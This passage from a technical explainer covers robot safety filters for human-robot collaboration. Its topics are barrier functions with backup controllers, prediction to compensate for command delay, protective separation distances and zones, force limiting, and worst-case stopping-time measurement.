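Their barrier function relies on a *backup controller*, a fixed rule that takes the robot to a small region known to be safe. For the cart in the first section, the rule could be full braking, and the region could be all states in which the cart is at rest in front of the wall. A state counts as safe if the backup controller can take the robot from there to the region without breaking a limit. The filter covers the time between samples by requiring the barrier condition to hold at every state the robot could reach within one decision interval, whatever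 its command. If no command satisfies the condition, the backup controller takes over.

Now suppose each command takes effect n decision intervals after the software computes it. The filter stores the last n commands, which are already on their way to the motors. At each decision it:

1. simulates the robot forward under the stored commands, to find the state in which the new command will take effect;
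2. chooses a command that satisfies the barrier condition in that predicted state;
3. adds this command to the store and drops the oldest one.

Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s and commands are delayed by 40 ms, or two 20 ms intervals. If the two stored commands are full acceleration, the cart will travel 44 mm and reach 1.2 m/s before a new command can act. It then needs 144 mm to stop, so the filter must check for at least 188 mm of free space now. If the stored commands are full braking, 100 mm is enough. With a fixed reserve for the delay, the filter would have to require 188 mm in both cases, which is why Singletary and colleagues prefer a prediction.

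The proof requires an accurate model and a known delay that is a whole number of intervals. An uncertainty set around the predicted state can account for small errors in either, but it makes the condition stricter.

They tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. The controller estimated the Segway's state from noisy sensor data. With the ordinary barrier condition, the Segway stayed within the limit at 40 Hz but exceeded it at 20 Hz, and also when commands took effect 30 ms late. With the stricter condition, it stayed within the limit in all these tests.

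The result shows that a filter that works without delay can fail with a delay of 30 ms. It doesn't show how much of the fix came from predicting the state and how much from the uncertainty set. The software also enforced the condition only at the ten points of the predicted backup motion closest to the limit, so the tested filter covered less of the motion than the theory does.

In the example with 40 ms of extra reaction time, the filter can calculate the robot's share, 40 of the 104 mm, from the stored commands. The other 64 mm depend on what the person does, which can't be predicted from those commands, so they still need a worst-case assumption.

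### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

The main objection to these distances and sets is that they take up too much space. In the 680 mm example, 480 mm allow for a person who walks straight at the robot until it has stopped. Most people near a robot arm don't do this. If the person stands still, 200 mm would be enough, and the robot loses working time whenever it slows down for an approach that doesn't happen.

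Better sensors reduce the uncertainty terms but not the assumed walking speed. The German accident insurers' association DGUV also assumes 1.6 m/s for three-dimensional detection zones.

One response is to check more often. Thumm and Althoff's arm brakes only while a check fails and can continue as soon as a new path passes, so it slows only briefly when a person comes close for a moment. Their equal success rates with random goals support this, though only for one recorded movement.

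Another is to arrange the workplace so that the caution slows work less. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) records where people stand in a robot cell, proposes new zones from that record, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and space. The robot stops when someone enters the inner zone, and its permitted speed rises linearly from there to the edge of the outer zone. With the speed formula above and a reaction time of 100 ms, the zones could end at 160 and 680 mm, plus the sensing reserve. Halfway between them, the linear rule allows 0.5 m/s and the formula 0.55 m/s, so the simpler rule is slightly more cautious. Zones based on past positions can reduce how often the robot has to slow down, but the record can't justify a shorter stopping distance, because someone may walk outside the recorded positions.

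The standard also permits *power and force limiting*, in which the robot may touch a person as long as the contact stays below set limits. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* derives a speed limit for this mode that depends on the masses, the contact stiffness and the permitted force, but not on the reaction time. A robot that stays within this speed limit can keep working next to a person, if its tool and load are also harmless.

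The opposite objection, that an assumption may be too optimistic, is more serious because the guarantee then fails. A hand that moves faster than 2 m/s leaves the computed set. In the example, a robot that brakes at 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5 m/s² needs 105 mm more distance, about as much as 40 ms of extra reaction time would add. Worn brakes or a heavier load could weaken the braking in this way.

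Engineers can measure the stopping time, but a few measurements can miss the worst case. According to the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics, engineers who measure the response time under ISO 13855:2024, the standard for placing protective devices, use the highest of ten measurements. If one stop in a hundred takes unusually long, ten measurements will include no slow stop about 90% of the time.

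This matters most for robots whose stopping time varies. A walking humanoid can't stop by just locking its joints, because it would fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that the robot's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and the phase of its step, and that it may be walking towards the person. The study limits the robot's speed and route, uses the longest stopping time measured, and presents the resulting distance as a worst-case bound rather than a certified value.
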